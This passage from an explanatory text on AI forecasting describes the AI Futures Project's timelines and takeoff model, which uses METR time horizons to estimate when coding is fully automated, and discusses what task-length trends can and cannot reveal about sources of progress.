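The AI Futures Project instead extrapolates from observed task lengths. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes its newer model, which uses METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute it would take to fully automate coding. The model predicts full automation about three to five years later than the project's previous model did, largely because it models a smaller speedup in research from AI before that point.

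A trend in task lengths already includes any gains from value functions, step feedback, human data and longer training tasks, so a forecaster who uses it should not subtract those gains again. But the trend doesn't show which of these techniques produced the growth. If developers have advanced mainly on work that a program can check, the trend may slow when they turn to other work, and forecasters would have little warning from past task lengths alone.
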